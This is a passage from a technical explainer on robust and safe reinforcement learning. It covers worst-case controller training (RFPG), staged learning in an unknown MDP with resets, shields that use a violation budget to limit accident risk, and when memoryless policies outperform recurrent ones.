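| Trained for the average of ten | −119 | −173 | −230 |
| RFPG trained on ten | −133 | −149 | −220 |
| RFPG trained on the full list | not reported | not reported | −206 |

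RFPG does worse on average but better in the worst case, as it should.

Galesloot and colleagues also tried replacing the worst environment in each round with a random one, as in domain randomisation. This worked almost as well on network scheduling, which has only 140 environments. On power management, it produced much worse controllers, and their performance fluctuated widely during training.

These experiments can't show how much memory contributes, because they include no memoryless controller. In most of the problems the controller would need memory even in a known environment, since it can't see the full state. In a small example with three possible obstacle positions, the agent can't detect its own position, only whether there is an obstacle in its row. RFPG's controller for this example uses two memory states to work out the obstacle's position, and its worst-case penalty is equivalent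 to at most a 2 per cent chance of hitting the obstacle once.

### Learning inside one unknown environment

A learning algorithm that runs inside a single unknown environment is itself a history-dependent policy, because it chooses its actions using the data it has collected so far. The algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues learns to reach a target in an MDP whose transition probabilities are unknown but fixed. It can return to the initial state at any time. It needs memory to count how often each action has led from one state to another, and it regularly computes a deterministic memoryless policy from these counts.

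The learner works in stages. In stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ. It then collects enough data to find a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best value, with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ if the assumption is correct. It lowers its estimates to allow for sampling error. For example, if an action leads to the target in 600 of 1,000 trials, the true probability is within about 0.05 of 0.6 at 99 per cent confidence, so the learner uses 0.55.

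In the first example MDP, with the actions "wait", "try" and "gamble", the smallest non-zero probability is 0.2, and always trying beats always gambling by 0.05. From stage 5 onwards, 1/2ᵏ is at most 1/32, below both numbers, so any policy whose value is close enough to the best must be "always try". The probability that at least one stage from the fifth onwards fails is at most 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 1/16. In general, Palasamudram and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the learner produces only optimal policies after some finite stage.

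The learner can't tell when it has reached that stage, because this depends on the unknown probabilities. A door that has stayed shut for 1,000 pushes may be locked, or it may open once in 100,000 pushes. No algorithm is certain to find a nearly optimal policy after a fixed amount of data without further knowledge, such as the smallest transition probability. The guarantee therefore holds in each environment separately, and no single amount of data is enough for all of them. An adversary that knew when the learner would stop could choose an environment that takes longer to learn.

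The guarantee also depends on the resets, because it covers the policies that the learner eventually produces, not its success while learning. Without resets, a dead end could be permanent, and the learner might fail before it had enough data to produce a good policy. The learner also combines all its counts, so an adversary that chooses the environment at every step could make them misleading.

### Limiting the risk while learning

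Some systems must limit their mistakes during training. A *shield* is a program that restricts the actions a learning agent may take. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) design a shield for unknown environments. The agent tries to maximise its reward, while the shield keeps the probability of an accident below a chosen limit.

The shield needs some data from earlier runs or a simulator. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use these data to compute a set of possible distributions for each state and action, so that with high confidence every set contains the true distribution. The shield then guards against a per-step adversary that may choose any distribution from these sets, depending on the history. This problem is sa-rectangular, so the safest policy needs no memory. But always following that policy could leave the agent with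 little reward. To allow other safe policies too, the shield has to keep in memory how much risk the agent may still take, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call its *violation budget*.

Suppose the limit is 0.1. A fast route leads to a ledge with probability at most 0.2 and otherwise to a road. On the ledge, even the safest policy has an accident with probability 0.3 in the worst case, while on the road the agent can avoid accidents altogether. The fast route uses at least 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 of the budget, so the shield allows it. The agent can save the rest for the road, where its budget may be up to 0.05:

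0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1.

If it reached the road with a budget of 0, it could take no further risks. The current state therefore doesn't determine which actions are safe.

If the probability of landing on the ledge could be as high as 0.4, the fast route would use 0.12, which exceeds the budget. The agent could stay within the budget by taking the fast route with probability 5/6 and a risk-free route otherwise.

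Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that the shield allows exactly the policies that are safe against the per-step adversary. If the sets contain the true probabilities, the limit also holds in the real environment, during and after learning. The real environment doesn't change, so the shield may rule out policies that are safe there, but the sets shrink as more data come in. In their experiments, an earlier type of shield that used single estimates instead of sets sometimes let the agent exceed the limit.

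The limit applies to each run, so accidents can still add up over a long training period. With a limit of 0.01, 1,000 runs could include ten accidents on average. The shield also doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a good policy among the safe ones.

### When a memoryless policy does better

A policy with memory can always ignore it, so the best policy with memory is at least as good as the best memoryless one. This may not hold for trained policies. In Yamin and colleagues' gridworld, the memoryless agent did better than the recurrent one when both were told the environment. A short training time can make this worse. Galesloot and colleagues keep their controllers small because large ones take much longer to train, and OpenAI found that recurrent policies learned more slowly when the fixed range of training environments was wider. But Peng and colleagues' recurrent policy learned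 faster than their memoryless ones.

A memoryless policy can also do well if one cautious action suits every environment. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map. In training, it can learn to read every map perfectly, so reading the map works better there. But if it misreads more than 5 per cent of new maps, it should look through the windows in every new zoo.

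If policies with and without memory do equally well in an experiment, the test environments may not require different actions, a case that Yamin and colleagues' theorem on memory leaves out. An experimenter could check for this by giving a memoryless policy the identity of its environment as an input. If the policy's success rate doesn't improve, the experiment offers little evidence about the value of memory.
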